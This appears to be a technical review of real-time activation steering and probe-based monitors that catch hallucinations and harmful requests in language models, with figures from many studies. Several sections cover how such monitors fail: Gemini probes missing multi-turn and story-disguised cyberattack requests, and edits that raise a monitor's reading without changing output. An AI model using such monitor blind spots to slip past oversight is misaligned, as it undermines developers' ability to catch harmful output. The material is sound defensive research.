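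DIRECTER, Kang and Kim's method for following instructions, uses more forward passes for some tokens than for others. On Llama 3.1 8B, a token takes one pass if the model is confident, and up to seven if DIRECTER has to keep halving the number of steered layers from 32 down to one. If 80% of tokens needed one pass and the rest needed three, the average would be 1.4 passes per token. This variation complicates continuous batching, because requests in the same batch would need different numbers of passes before their next token. DIRECTER also ranks the layers after prefill, which delays the first token.

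### How long backtracking makes a reader wait

Chat services usually stream an answer, showing each token as the model produces it. A service that may later delete tokens can either show them immediately or withhold them until they are safe from deletion. Showing them immediately avoids delay, but the reader may see a false claim before the system deletes it.

FASB, Cheng and colleagues' backtracking method, can still discard the first token until the tenth has passed its check. If the system shows only tokens that can no longer be discarded, the reader sees nothing for about 0.6 seconds after decoding begins, at the 61 ms per token measured for Llama 3.3 70B. The text then appears at the normal pace, nine tokens behind the model.

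The table gives times for a 100-token answer. It leaves out prefill and assumes that checking and deleting take no time. In the rows with a detection, the probe fires at token 12, as in the earlier example about chewing gum.

| Procedure | First token shown | Last token shown |
|---|---|---|
| No backtracking | 0.06 s | 6.10 s |
| Delete ten tokens, no detection | 0.61 s | 6.10 s |
| Delete ten tokens, one detection | 0.61 s | 6.71 s |
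| Restart the answer, no detection | 6.10 s | 6.10 s |
| Restart the answer, one detection | 0.79 s | 6.83 s |

Regenerating ten tokens adds another 0.61 seconds, but the reader would hardly notice a pause because FASB deletes text only once and can then show each replacement token as soon as the model produces it. A method that could backtrack repeatedly would have to keep withholding text, so the reader would wait about 0.7 seconds for the next word after each detection.

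Deleting ten tokens lets readers see text sooner than restarting the whole answer does, an advantage the quality scores don't measure. If a later check can delete everything, the system can't safely show the first word until the answer is complete or the restart has happened. For a 100-token answer without errors, the wait is six seconds with restarting and 0.6 seconds with ten-token deletion. For text that nobody reads as it appears, such as a report prepared overnight, this delay doesn't matter and restarting only adds computation.

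Deleting tokens wastes a larger share of computation when the answer is short. Ten deleted tokens add 10% to the work of generating a 100-token answer but 50% for a 20-token answer. If a probe detected an error more than ten tokens after it began, the system would have to delete more tokens, and withholding 20 tokens would double the initial wait to about 1.2 seconds.

### Use in products

Companies already read activations in live services. Blum and colleagues cite probes that Google runs in Gemini to detect misuse, and sparse-autoencoder probes that the Japanese company Rakuten uses to find personal information. They also cite Anthropic's tests on production traffic, where a probe that uses little compute selects requests for a more compute-intensive check. All three systems monitor activations without editing them, so they are not evidence that any of these companies uses dynamic steering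 in a product.

Monitoring is easier to add to a server than steering. The server can copy a probe's score off the GPU after the forward pass has finished, and a service can run the probe on a separate model, as Rakuten does. A steering edit has to be ready before the next layer starts, and an error in it directly changes the user's answer.

ORIGAMI makes such edits fast enough for commercial use, but it is still a prototype. It does not fully separate the memory of methods running at the same time, nor does it check that user-supplied kernels are safe to record in a graph. Blum and colleagues say a production system would need to do both.

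## The monitor that triggers steering and its errors

A system that steers only when something is wrong can't be more selective than the detector that triggers it. The detector can raise a false alarm on text that needs no correction, or miss text that does. Most detectors compute a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold chosen by developers. A higher threshold gives fewer false alarms but more misses. Developers calibrate the detector by setting the threshold on example text, so that it has a known error rate or, for a gate with a budget, fires on a known share of tokens.

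### How false alarms add up over an answer

Suppose each token of a correct answer has an independent 0.1% chance of a false alarm. The chance that a 500-token answer contains at least one is

1 − 0.999⁵⁰⁰ ≈ 39%

If a monitor has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm on each token, and these errors are independent, the chance of at least one false alarm in 2,000 tokens is 86%. Keeping that chance to 1% over 500 tokens would require a rate of about one false alarm in 50,000 tokens.

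The harm from a false alarm depends on what the alarm triggers. If a monitor that decides token by token fires wrongly, it adds one unnecessary steering adjustment. In FASB, which uses backtracking, a single false alarm causes the system to delete some of the generated text and steer the rest of the answer.

In practice, false alarms are not independent, because neighbouring tokens share most of their context. If they come in runs of ten, a rate of 0.1% per token puts false alarms in only about 5% of 500-token answers. The total number of false alarms is the same as if they were independent, but they fall in fewer answers.

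Averaging the score over several tokens reduces random noise. If scores on correct text follow a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of 3.09 gives a false-alarm rate of 0.1% for single tokens. The average of ten independent scores varies much less, so a threshold of 0.98 gives the same rate for blocks of ten. The table shows the chance of detecting each of two errors, a wrong date that raises one token's score by 5 and a false clause that raises ten tokens' scores by 2 each.

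| Error | Single tokens | Ten-token average |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong date | 97% | 7% |
| False clause | 77% | 99.9% |

Averaging the scores helps detect long errors, but it hides short ones and delays the alarm. Correlation between the scores removes much of the benefit. If every pair of scores in a block has a correlation of 0.5, the threshold for averages has to rise to 2.29, and the chance of detecting the false clause falls from 99.9% to 35%.

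### Detecting fabricated names and dates during generation

In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes to flag fabricated entities, such as names, dates and citations, while a model writes a long answer. They chose entities because an entity occupies specific tokens, whereas a claim may not be complete until the end of a sentence.

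To obtain labels, the researchers had models answer thousands of factual prompts. Claude 4 Sonnet, with web search, then picked out the entities in the answers and marked each as supported, unsupported or impossible to verify. The researchers counted the last two as fabricated. A person who checked 50 labels agreed with 84% of them. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in rewritten Wikipedia passages. The annotation process caught 80.6% of the errors and wrongly flagged 15.8% of the unchanged entities.

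The simpler probe is linear and reads one layer near the top of the model. The other probe adds LoRA adapters (small trainable additions to the model's weights) to the layers below. An entity's score is the highest score among its tokens, because in a phrase such as "born in 2002" only the last digits may be wrong.

The table gives results for Llama 3.3 70B. The first number is the AUC, the probability that a fabricated entity scores higher than a correct one (0.5 is chance). The second is the share of fabricated entities detected when the threshold allows false alarms on 10% of correct ones. For the mathematics problems, which have few entities, both numbers refer to whole answers.

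| Test | Next-token entropy | Linear probe | LoRA probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| LongFact, long factual answers | 0.71 / 30% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.90 / 72% |
| HealthBench, long medical answers | 0.65 / 24% | 0.87 / 65% | 0.91 / 71% |
| TriviaQA, short answers | 0.84 / 55% | 0.95 / 86% | 0.98 / 95% |
| MATH, mathematics problems | 0.69 / 32% | 0.86 / 69% | 0.88 / 65% |

On four other models with 7 billion to 24 billion parameters, the LoRA probe's AUC on LongFact was between 0.87 and 0.90.

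These probes are much better than entropy, but they still make many errors. At a 10% false-alarm rate, an answer with ten correct entities has a 65% chance of at least one false alarm, if the errors are independent. The scoring leaves out words that are not part of an entity, and a live monitor can raise false alarms on those too. But some of the apparent misses may be correct entities that were mislabeled.

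Obeso and colleagues tested the effect of such errors by stopping an answer and replacing it with "I don't know" as soon as any token's score passed 0.5. On SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, the share of questions Llama 3.3 70B attempted fell from 76.1% to 19.1%, and its accuracy on those it attempted rose from 27.9% to 50.4%. Wrong answers fell from 55% of all questions to 9%, but correct answers also fell, from 21% to 10%. The researchers consider the probes too unreliable for production use.

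Such a probe also triggers steering late. It reads the model at 95% of its depth (layer 76 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B), after the middle layers have processed the token, so steering at a middle layer can affect only later tokens unless the system backtracks. In one test set, half of the labelled entities were at most five tokens long and a tenth were longer than about 13, so backtracking by ten tokens would usually remove a whole entity but sometimes leave its beginning.

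The LoRA probe also changes the model it monitors. Without a constraint, the adapters lowered Llama 3.1 8B's MMLU accuracy from 70.9% to 63.4%. A penalty for changing the model's predictions restored the accuracy and kept the AUC at 0.89. A linear probe leaves the model unchanged, which makes it easier to combine with an existing steering vector.

### Other subjects and other kinds of error

The HealthBench result shows transfer to new questions more than to a new subject, because the training data contained no HealthBench answers but the training prompts already covered medicine. MATH is a harder test of transfer, and the probes did well on it. The probes also transferred better from long answers to short ones than the reverse. Those trained only on short answers had an AUC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, while the gap in the opposite direction was less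 than 0.05.

*Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?* (2026) reports less encouraging results on transfer. It trained classifiers on individual neurons in six subject areas and five models, and found that the neurons associated with false answers differ between subjects. The MATH result may differ because a probe that reads the whole activation could transfer better than one built on a few neurons.

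The form of a sentence can also mislead a probe. *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026) trained probes on simple factual statements and tested them on negated versions. In layers 4 to 10, the probes were almost perfect on the original statements but had an AUC of about zero on the negated ones, so they ranked false negations as truer than true ones. Probes in the middle layers did not make this error. A gate at an early layer could therefore steer the model away from a correction the user would want, such as "gum does not stay in your stomach".

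Probes can also miss types of falsehood that were not in their training data. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026), probes on Llama 3.3 70B had an AUC above 0.95 on the type of data they were trained on, and for several types, training on one also worked on the others. But the probes detected sycophantic lies only when the training data included them. Training on all the types together gave good results on each, so broad training data can fix some of these failures.

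Obeso and colleagues identify another gap, errors that state a false relationship between real things. For example, a sentence may credit a real scientist with a real prize that someone else won. *Streaming Hallucination Detection in Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) addresses reasoning errors, a different kind of error, which it treats as a state that develops over many steps. It leaves open how a system could use that signal to intervene.

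A probe that ranks text equally well in two domains may still need a different threshold in each if errors are more common in one. *HalluScan* (2026) measured this with F1, a score that combines the share of errors found with the share of alarms that are correct. Hallucinations appeared in 93% of answers to its scientific questions and 2.5% of answers to its common-sense questions. Thresholds chosen in domains with many errors scored 0.82 to 0.85 in other such domains, but 0.06 on the common-sense questions. They were almost useless there, since flagging every answer would score 0.05.

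Published scores for whole answers may also overestimate how well a monitor can gate steering at individual tokens. *Temporal Multi-Signal Fusion for Token-Level Hallucination Detection* (2026) notes that probes score lower when they locate each wrong token than when they judge a complete response.

### Calibrating with steering switched on

Steering changes later readings, so a threshold set on unsteered text makes the detector fire at the wrong rate. For example, if a gate steers tokens with low alignment readings, and unsteered readings have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, a threshold of −0.84 selects 20% of tokens. In the linear model from the stability proof for CLABS, with φ = 0.6 and g = 0.5, steering a share r of the tokens raises the average reading by 1.25r. If the spread of the readings stays the same, the gate steers only about 15% of tokens. Raising the threshold to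 −0.59 brings the share back to 20%.

Eshraghi and colleagues find the right threshold by bisection. In each trial, they generate text from 100 calibration prompts with steering on, count the steered tokens and adjust the threshold, halving the range of possible values. Ten trials narrow the range to about a thousandth of its original width and require 1,000 short generations. The researchers repeat the procedure for every budget and every variant of a gate.

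They explain the failure of unsteered calibration by saying that each edit lowers the alignment the gate responds to. This gets the direction of the effect wrong, because lower alignment would make the gate open more often and exceed its budget.

This procedure controls how often the gate opens but doesn't measure the gate's accuracy. Measuring false alarms and misses under steering would require labelled examples of steered text. FASB, by Cheng and colleagues, avoids the problem by making no further checks once steering begins, but it then can't detect an error in the replacement text.

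### Using one direction to detect and to steer

Many methods use the same vector v to measure a behaviour and to change it. If v has length one, adding αv to the activation h raises the reading h·v by exactly α, whatever the model writes next. With α = 2, the reading at a token in a false answer might rise from 1.0 to 3.0, and a monitor that reads the edited activation would record a success even though the model goes on to produce the same false word.

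The two gates of Eshraghi and colleagues, CFP and CLABS, avoid this direct effect. They read layer 16 before adding the vector there, and earlier edits have changed only the layers above, so the reading depends only on the words in the context. It can still mislead if steering produces words associated with the behaviour but not the behaviour itself, such as talk of honesty in a dishonest answer.

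Methods that read and edit at many layers are more vulnerable to monitor errors, because an early edit can affect later readings. In DSAS, an early edit that lowers the toxicity estimate makes the later gates steer less. If the edit lowered the estimate without making the output less toxic, those gates reduce steering too soon.

Evidence on how often this happens is indirect. The edits in *Detection Without Correction* corrected no false answers, which suggests that moving a reading need not change the text, although the edits were weak. Eshraghi and colleagues judged toxicity and emotion with separate classifiers given only the text, so a shifted reading can't explain the effects they report. A direct test would record the internal reading and an outside judgement for each answer, and check whether the two diverge as steering gets stronger.

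A monitor can also read the hidden states of a separate observer model, which processes only the generated text and so is not directly affected by edits to the generator's hidden states. *Grounding Probes* (2026) detects hallucinations this way. Obeso and colleagues also found that a probe on one model could detect fabricated entities in another model's text, usually with an AUC within 0.02 to 0.04 of its AUC on its own model's text. However, the observer needs its own forward pass for every token.

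### Error rates of probes built for Gemini

*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026), from Google DeepMind, is the fullest account of probes for a commercial model. It describes the team's probes, which detect requests for help with cyberattacks in prompts to Gemini 2.5 Flash. The findings informed the probes that Google now runs in Gemini.

The researchers tested several ways of combining the readings from a prompt's tokens into one score. One linear probe averages over the whole prompt. Another keeps a moving average and takes its highest value. The probe they selected for further tests computes a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and takes the highest. The last column of the table gives results for Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which read and judged each prompt. All figures are percentages.

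| Prompts | Whole average | Moving average | Ten-token windows | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *False alarms* | | | | |
| Ordinary, short | 1.05 | 1.01 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| Ordinary, very long | 0.5 | 13.55 | 1.23 | 0.7 |
| Harmless security questions | 11.41 | 16.78 | 6.71 | 14.09 |
| *Misses* | | | | |
| Short attacks | 13.69 | 11.37 | 8.58 | 8.58 |
| Very long attacks | 99.13 | 1.73 | 3.03 | 6.06 |
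| Attacks over several turns | 63.32 | 5.41 | 26.25 | 13.51 |
| Attacks disguised as stories | 47.56 | 14.15 | 42.46 | 20.65 |

Both missed requests and false alarms become more common as prompts get longer. Averaging over the whole prompt dilutes short harmful requests so much that the probe misses nearly all of them. Taking the highest moving average finds these requests, but its false-alarm rate rises from 1% on short prompts to nearly 14% on ordinary long ones, which averaged more than 900,000 tokens, because longer prompts have more chances to produce a high reading. Ten-token windows with learned weights largely avoid both problems, but they still miss a quarter of the attacks spread over several turns and many of the disguised ones.

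Because attacks are rare, Kramár and colleagues weighted false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as misses when setting the threshold. If one request in 10,000 were an attack, a million short requests would include 100 attacks. The selected probe would catch about 91 of them and raise about 7,000 false alarms.

A second check can remove many of these errors. Kramár and colleagues accept the probe's decision when its score is very high or very low, and send uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash. Sending Flash about 8% of prompts gave a lower weighted error than either the probe or Flash alone, at roughly a fiftieth of the cost of having Flash judge every prompt, although the margins of error are wide. A steering system could use such a check before it deletes text or stops an answer, but not before it edits the next layer, because that edit must happen before a second model could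 respond.

These figures are for prompts, and Kramár and colleagues did not test whether a probe could flag an answer while the model was writing it. Their probes also do not trigger steering, so the calibration problem described above does not arise.

### Keeping a monitor accurate

Labeling the data costs more than training the probes. Obeso and colleagues paid about $0.70 to annotate each long answer. At that rate, the 22,000 long answers in their training data would cost about $15,400, while training a LoRA probe on Llama 3.1 8B takes less than two hours on one H100. For each of their smaller-scale tests, they annotated 2,000 answers, which would cost about $1,400. Kramár and colleagues found that computing costs were 22 times as high for training on very long prompts as for training on short ones, so they looked for a probe that could learn from short prompts alone.

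A probe is trained on the activations of one version of a model, so updating the model can make the probe inaccurate. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* found that the directions for sycophantic lying and for other kinds of falsehood are less alike in chat models than in the base models they came from, which shows that further training can move such directions. Developers don't have to collect all the labels again after an update. Obeso and colleagues trained a probe for Mistral Small 24B on Llama 3.1 8B's answers, and its AUC was within 0.02 of that of a probe trained on Mistral's own answers. Developers could therefore run the updated model over the old labelled text and refit the probe. They would still need new answers to set the threshold, and new steered answers if the probe controls a gate. Changing the steering vector or its strength requires the same recalibration, even if the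 model stays the same.

Developers can use logs to find out why an answer went wrong. The prompt and the finished text don't show which tokens the software steered, and CLABS decides partly at random. For a 500-token answer, storing one reading, one gate decision and one strength per token takes a few kilobytes, while storing the full activations at one layer of Llama 3.1 8B would take about 4 megabytes.

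Human review is harder to scale. At the 39% false-alarm rate from the opening example, a service that produced 10,000 correct answers a day would send about 3,900 of them to reviewers. Reviewers also have to check a random sample of unflagged answers, because they would never find a miss by reviewing only the alarms. If errors are rare, that sample has to be large, and each factual check may require a search for sources.

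## Whether real-time steering makes answers more factual

Steering with an imperfect monitor is worthwhile if people end up reading fewer false statements. This depends on four premises, each with less evidence than the one before. The model's activations must contain a signal of falsehood, and steering along that signal must change what the model asserts. The model must also give more correct answers, not just fewer answers. Finally, the improvement must extend from short benchmark questions to long free text.

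### How TruthfulQA defines truth

Most of the evidence comes from one benchmark, *TruthfulQA*. Lin, Hilton and Evans (2021) designed it to test for what they call imitative falsehoods, false statements that a model learns because people often write them. They wrote questions that some people would get wrong because of a mistaken belief, such as whether coughing can stop a heart attack. They tested these questions on the largest version of GPT-3 and dropped the ones it consistently answered correctly, which left 437. They then added 380 similar questions without testing them first. The benchmark therefore measures resistance to popular myths more than general factual accuracy.

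An answer counts as truthful if it asserts nothing false, so "no comment" and true but irrelevant remarks both qualify. The best model in the original tests, GPT-3 with a prompt that encouraged truthful answers, was truthful on 58% of questions, but only 21% of its answers were both truthful and informative. A person with internet access scored 94% and 87% on the same measures. An outside reader disagreed with the reference answers on 7 of 100 questions, so even a perfect model might fall somewhat short of 100%.

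The multiple-choice version only compares the probabilities of ready-made answers. Suppose a model gives a probability of 0.002 to the true reference answer about swallowed gum, 0.001 to the false one, and 0.05 to a false sentence that isn't on the list. It passes the multiple-choice test, but when it writes its own answer, it will probably write the unlisted false sentence. The test also can't detect evasiveness, because the model has no chance to evade the question.

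Steering can raise one kind of score while barely changing the other. When Li and colleagues applied Inference-Time Intervention (ITI) to LLaMA-7B, using 5% of the questions to find the directions, True*Info rose from 30.5% to 43.5%, while multiple-choice accuracy rose only from 25.7% to 25.9%. The opposite can also happen, as the tests on other question sets below show.

### From a signal to a changed answer

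The probes described earlier support the first premise well. Li and colleagues also report a gap of about 40 percentage points between a probe's accuracy at classifying answers and the model's accuracy at generating them, which they take as a sign that the model encodes more accurate information than its answers reflect. The comparison is uneven because a probe only has to classify a finished answer, and random guessing would be right half the time. A probe trained on TruthfulQA may also learn to recognise the typical wording of popular myths rather than falsehood in general.

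To test whether the direction of steering matters, Li and colleagues steered LLaMA-7B along random directions as a control. True*Info was 31.2%, almost the same as without steering. Steering at the same strength setting along the difference in means between true and false answers gave 42.3%, so the effect depends on the direction and doesn't come simply from disturbing the model. The effect was larger on two versions of LLaMA-7B trained to follow instructions, where True*Info rose from 32.5% to 65.1% (Alpaca) and from 51.5% to 74.0% (Vicuna).

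These results are for static steering. In *Adaptive Activation Steering*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested the added effect of varying the steering strength. For each training question, their method, ACT, takes the difference between the average activations of true and false answers. It then clusters these differences and trains separate probes for each cluster. At each token, it adds the vectors of all the clusters, with the probe-scaled strength described earlier. The table gives True*Info for LLaMA-7B with each part of the method switched on or off.

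| | Fixed strength | Strength set by the probe |
|---|---|---|
| One vector | 27.6% | 29.7% |
| Several vectors | 40.4% | 42.3% |

The unsteered model scored 23.1%. Adjusting the steering strength at each token added about 2 points, while using several vectors added nearly 13. Most of ACT's gain thus came from using several vectors, which doesn't depend on what happens during generation.

Human raters confirmed the gain but found it smaller than the automatic judge's scores indicated. They rated 23.4% of the unsteered model's answers truthful, compared with 24.0% for the automatic judge. With ACT, they rated 47.9% truthful, compared with 58.0% for the automatic judge. On LLaMA2-7B-Chat, however, the improvement was slightly larger in the human ratings.

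Wang, Chen and colleagues report that ACT raised the MC1 score from 25.3% to 28.8% on LLaMA-7B and from 33.8% to 36.7% on the newer LLaMA2-7B-Chat. Cheng and colleagues, who developed the backtracking method FASB, list ACT's score as 28.8%, below the 33.4% they give for unsteered LLaMA2-7B-Chat. That comparison is not evidence against ACT, because the 28.8% comes from LLaMA-7B.

### Steering compared with examples in the prompt

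A developer with true and false answers to build a steering vector from could instead put example questions with true answers in the prompt. Both teams compared the two methods on LLaMA-7B, giving each about 5% of TruthfulQA's questions. The table shows True*Info, then multiple-choice accuracy, as percentages.

| Method | Li and colleagues | Wang, Chen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Unsteered | 30.5 / 25.7 | 23.0 / 24.8 |
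| ITI | 43.5 / 25.9 | 28.6 / 26.7 |
| ACT | – | 39.1 / 26.7 |
| Examples in the prompt | 49.5 / 32.5 | 39.5 / 35.1 |
| Examples and ITI | 51.4 / 32.5 | 39.4 / 34.2 |
| Examples and ACT | – | 46.6 / 35.5 |

(The columns aren't comparable with each other, because OpenAI withdrew the original judge model and Wang, Chen and colleagues had to use a replacement.)

Putting examples in the prompt worked better than ITI in both tests and about as well as ACT. Adding ITI to the examples helped little or not at all, while adding ACT gained 7 points. Steering may therefore usefully supplement prompting, but these results don't support using it as a replacement. Lin and colleagues designed TruthfulQA for models that have seen none of its questions, and they suspected that giving a model examples would overstate its truthfulness in real use. The same concern applies to steering vectors built from the benchmark.

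### More correct answers or fewer answers

True*Info only partly stops a model from scoring well by avoiding questions. Suppose a model answers 100 questions informatively and gets 40 right, for a True*Info of 40%. If steering turns 20 of its false answers into "no comment", 60% of its answers are truthful and 80% are informative, so True*Info rises to 48% even though the model still answers only 40 questions correctly.

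In the original GPT-3 results, multiplying the truthful rate by the informative rate greatly overstates the share of answers that were both. The model's answers were truthful 58% of the time and informative 63% of the time, with the 63% made up of 21% that were truthful and informative and 42% that were false and informative. Multiplying 58% by 63% gives 37%, well above the 21% that were both.

In those results, every false answer was informative, as one would expect, since a reply that avoids the question rarely asserts anything false. If the same holds elsewhere, the share of answers that are both truthful and informative is

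truthful + informative − 100%

This lets us re-examine ACT's results on larger LLaMA models, which were all given examples in the prompt. The informative share below is True*Info divided by the truthful share, and the last column uses the formula above. Each cell gives the percentage without ACT, then with it.

| Model size | Truthful | Informative | True*Info | Both (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
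| 7B | 43.2 → 54.2 | 91.4 → 86.0 | 39.5 → 46.6 | 34.6 → 40.2 |
| 13B | 51.3 → 67.0 | 84.6 → 68.7 | 43.4 → 46.0 | 35.9 → 35.7 |
| 33B | 52.0 → 65.2 | 82.3 → 76.1 | 42.8 → 49.6 | 34.3 → 41.3 |
| 65B | 58.1 → 72.3 | 84.0 → 69.7 | 48.8 → 50.4 | 42.1 → 42.0 |

On the 13B and 65B models, ACT raised the share of truthful answers by 14 to 16 percentage points, but by this estimate the share of answers that were both true and useful didn't change. On the other two models, about half of the increase was real improvement. Wang, Chen and colleagues themselves found that without examples in the prompt, replies such as "I have no comments" became more common as models got larger, and that steering did not scale well beyond 7 billion parameters.

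FASB also made more answers truthful but fewer answers informative. Replacing a myth with "no comment" can still be an improvement, and "no comment" is the reference answer to some TruthfulQA questions. But a system can abstain without steering, for example by stopping when a probe fires, as Obeso and colleagues did. A fair test would compare how many correct answers steering and this kind of abstention each keep at the same rate of false answers.

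### A separate vector for each question

Wang, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide the best evidence, in *TruthFlow*, that steering can increase truthfulness without evasion. They argue that no single vector can correct the answers to every question, because the difference between true and false answers points in different directions for different questions. TruthFlow trains a small network to turn the activation at a question's last token, in steps, into a correction vector for that question. It keeps only the part of this vector that lies along a few directions, usually 10 to 20, that the training corrections have in common. It then adds the same resulting vector at one layer to every token of the question and answer.

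GPT-4 judged six chat models' answers to 409 questions not used for training. Each cell gives the percentage of answers that were truthful, then the percentage that were informative.

| Model | Unsteered | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 49.4 / 90.2 | 48.2 / 89.5 | 59.4 / 92.4 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2 / 93.9 | 51.6 / 91.9 | 58.7 / 92.2 |
| Llama 3 8B | 52.3 / 91.7 | 54.5 / 90.5 | 64.8 / 94.4 |
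| Mistral 7B v0.2 | 75.3 / 98.8 | 72.1 / 98.5 | 78.5 / 97.8 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 71.4 / 98.0 | 67.5 / 95.4 | 77.3 / 96.8 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 64.3 / 90.7 | 66.5 / 92.4 | 76.5 / 95.8 |

TruthFlow raised the share of truthful answers by 2 to 13 percentage points. Informativeness rose on three models and fell by less than 2 points on the others, so hedging can't explain most of the gain.

It is less clear whether the gain comes from fitting the vector to the question. On Llama 3, True*Info was 48.0% without steering and 48.2% with the network's full vector. Keeping only the part of that vector along the shared directions raised the score to 61.2%. On Gemma 2, the full vector raised the score from 58.3% to 64.7%, and restricting it in the same way raised the score to 73.4%. Much of the benefit may therefore come from what the corrections have in common. Adding the same average vector for every question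 would settle this, but the ablation does not include this test.

### Conflicting results for the same method

Other teams have re-run ITI more often than any other method, and their results conflict. Wang, Chen and colleagues found that it raised True*Info on LLaMA-7B from 23.1% to 29.9%, a smaller gain than in the original result. In TruthFlow's experiments, ITI lowered True*Info on four of the six models.

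Published results conflict most sharply on Llama 2 7B Chat. Cheng and colleagues report that ITI raised the model's True*Info score from 66.5% to 76.1%, while Wang, Cao and colleagues report a fall from 44.6% to 43.1%. The unsteered scores alone differ by 22 points, which is more than most of the gains in this literature. The two teams used different judge models and may also have used different prompts and steering strengths. Scores from different papers can't be ranked against each other, and a method's advantage within one paper may disappear under a different judge.

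These re-runs are useful checks, but they all come from teams proposing a rival method, who have less reason to find the best settings for an older one.

### Other question sets and longer text

The fourth premise has the weakest support. Li and colleagues applied the vectors they had built from TruthfulQA to two other question sets. Accuracy rose from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, a set of real Google queries, and from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA. But they measured accuracy only by comparing the probability of the correct answer with that of a false one written by GPT-4.

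Wang, Cao and colleagues had Llama 3 8B write answers to the same question sets and to HaluEval, a set of 10,000 questions for testing hallucination. Each cell gives the percentage of truthful answers, then True*Info.

| Question set | Unsteered | ITI | TruthFlow |
|---|---|---|---|
| HaluEval | 36.7 / 33.9 | 25.8 / 16.1 | 36.8 / 33.9 |
| Natural Questions | 57.8 / 50.4 | 49.2 / 38.1 | 58.0 / 51.2 |
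| TriviaQA | 64.0 / 55.4 | 58.6 / 46.9 | 64.9 / 56.5 |

ITI improved multiple-choice scores on Natural Questions and TriviaQA but made written answers on both datasets less truthful. These results come from different teams testing different models, so the answer format may not be the only reason they differ, but a gain on multiple choice doesn't guarantee a gain in free text.

TruthFlow's gains nearly disappear on these sets. It gives truthful answers to about 8 more questions out of 10,000 on HaluEval, 8 more out of 3,610 on Natural Questions and 32 more out of 3,610 on TriviaQA. A more cautious reading than the paper's is that TruthFlow does no harm on ordinary factual questions but hardly makes the answers more factual. Wang, Cao and colleagues call the improvements significant and the method highly transferable. One possible reason for the small gains is that most TruthfulQA questions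 prompt a model to repeat a myth, so a general tendency to contradict the obvious answer helps there. Answering ordinary questions depends more on whether the model has learned the fact.

All of these are short questions with short answers. A long answer contains many claims, and steering could make it look more accurate by making it shorter or vaguer. A good test would check every claim and count how many are correct. None of the truthfulness studies discussed here did this in its main experiments.

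### Image descriptions

In these studies, models that describe images produce the longest text. Yin, Chen and colleagues sort training questions into four clusters by meaning and build a truthfulness vector for each (*Dynamic Multimodal Activation Steering for Hallucination Mitigation in Large Vision-Language Models*, ICLR 2026). At run time, the software picks the vector whose cluster best matches the user's question. It also adds a second vector, built by contrasting clear images with noisy ones, to make the model rely more on the image.

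LLaVA 1.5, an open vision-language model, captioned 500 images in up to 512 tokens each. With real-time steering, the share of captions that mentioned an object not in the image fell from 51.0% to 30.8%, and the share of mentioned objects that were not there fell from 15.2% to 11.4%. An earlier method with fixed vectors reached 35.8% and 11.1%, so the newer method is better on the first measure and slightly worse on the second.

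The larger of the two improvements may partly reflect captions that mention fewer objects. If errors on different objects are independent, the figures imply about 4.3 objects per caption without steering and about 3.0 with it. If steered captions had still mentioned 4.3 objects, their better accuracy per object would have lowered the first measure only to about 41%. This estimate is rough because real errors aren't independent. The published measures don't count real objects that a caption leaves out.

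The caption result also provides little evidence about dynamic selection, because the software chooses the vector from the text of the request alone. If every image came with the same request for a caption, as is usual in this test, the software would have used the same vector for all 500. Yin and colleagues compared dynamic with fixed vectors on yes-or-no questions about images, and the dynamic vectors did better on all four subtasks with both models tested. With one fixed vector, QwenVL did worse on questions about position than it did without steering.

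### Keeping answers true while changing their style

The most favourable result for setting the strength at each token comes from work on keeping a model truthful while changing its style. Shen, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing Stylization and Truth via Disentangled Representation Steering*, found that steering a model towards a literary style makes it less truthful, because the directions for style and truth are similar in some attention heads. Their method, StyliTruth, finds separate sets of directions for style and truth and makes the two sets perpendicular in the heads they share. At each token, it pushes the activation along every direction in proportion to how far the activation falls short of the average for the wanted examples.

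StyliTruth was tested on Qwen 1.5 14B, with answers written in the style of Shakespeare and, in Chinese, of the novel *Dream of the Red Chamber*. In the Chinese test, 50.0% of its answers were both truthful and informative, compared with 29.2% for Contrastive Activation Addition. When the steering strength was not adjusted for each token, StyliTruth's score fell to 20.2%, according to the paper's table. This is probably a misprint for 29.2%, the only value that fits the combined score printed next to it.

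A drop of about 21 points is far larger than the 2 points that variable strength added in ACT. But the scores are all multiples of 1/72, which suggests the test had only 72 questions, and the size of the drop also depends on how well the researchers tuned the fixed strength. The result is about limiting the damage from style steering, not making the model more factual than it was. The main results table doesn't include an unsteered model, but one method that barely changed the style scored 59.7%, so StyliTruth probably still lost some truthfulness.

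### Edits that contain the answer

*Fusion Steering* (Chang and Yasin, 2025) belongs in a separate category because it uses the correct answer to build the edit. Chang and Yasin gave Gemma 2 2B a question with its correct answer and an explanation, and averaged each layer's activations over the answer and explanation. They then asked the question alone and moved the activations at every layer towards those averages. For each question, they tried five combinations of settings and kept the one whose output best matched the correct answer while remaining fluent.

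The researchers tested 260 SimpleQA questions that the model had originally answered incorrectly. With separate settings for the early, middle and late layers, it answered 34 of them (13.1%) correctly. With one setting for all layers, it answered 24 correctly. These figures are more informative as a limit than as a measure of what steering could achieve in use, because the researchers derived the edit from the correct answer and tuned it against that answer, which a deployed system wouldn't have. Even with that help, the model failed on 87% of the questions. Similarly, in Jumle's experiments, models rarely recovered a fact from a stored activation shift but nearly always used it when it was in the prompt.

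It therefore makes more sense for a system that can look up the right answer to put it in the prompt, as retrieval systems do, than to encode it in an activation edit. The main comparisons in the truthfulness studies above don't include retrieval. They are mostly with other steering methods, with changes to how the model picks its next token and, in the two earliest studies, with examples in the prompt.

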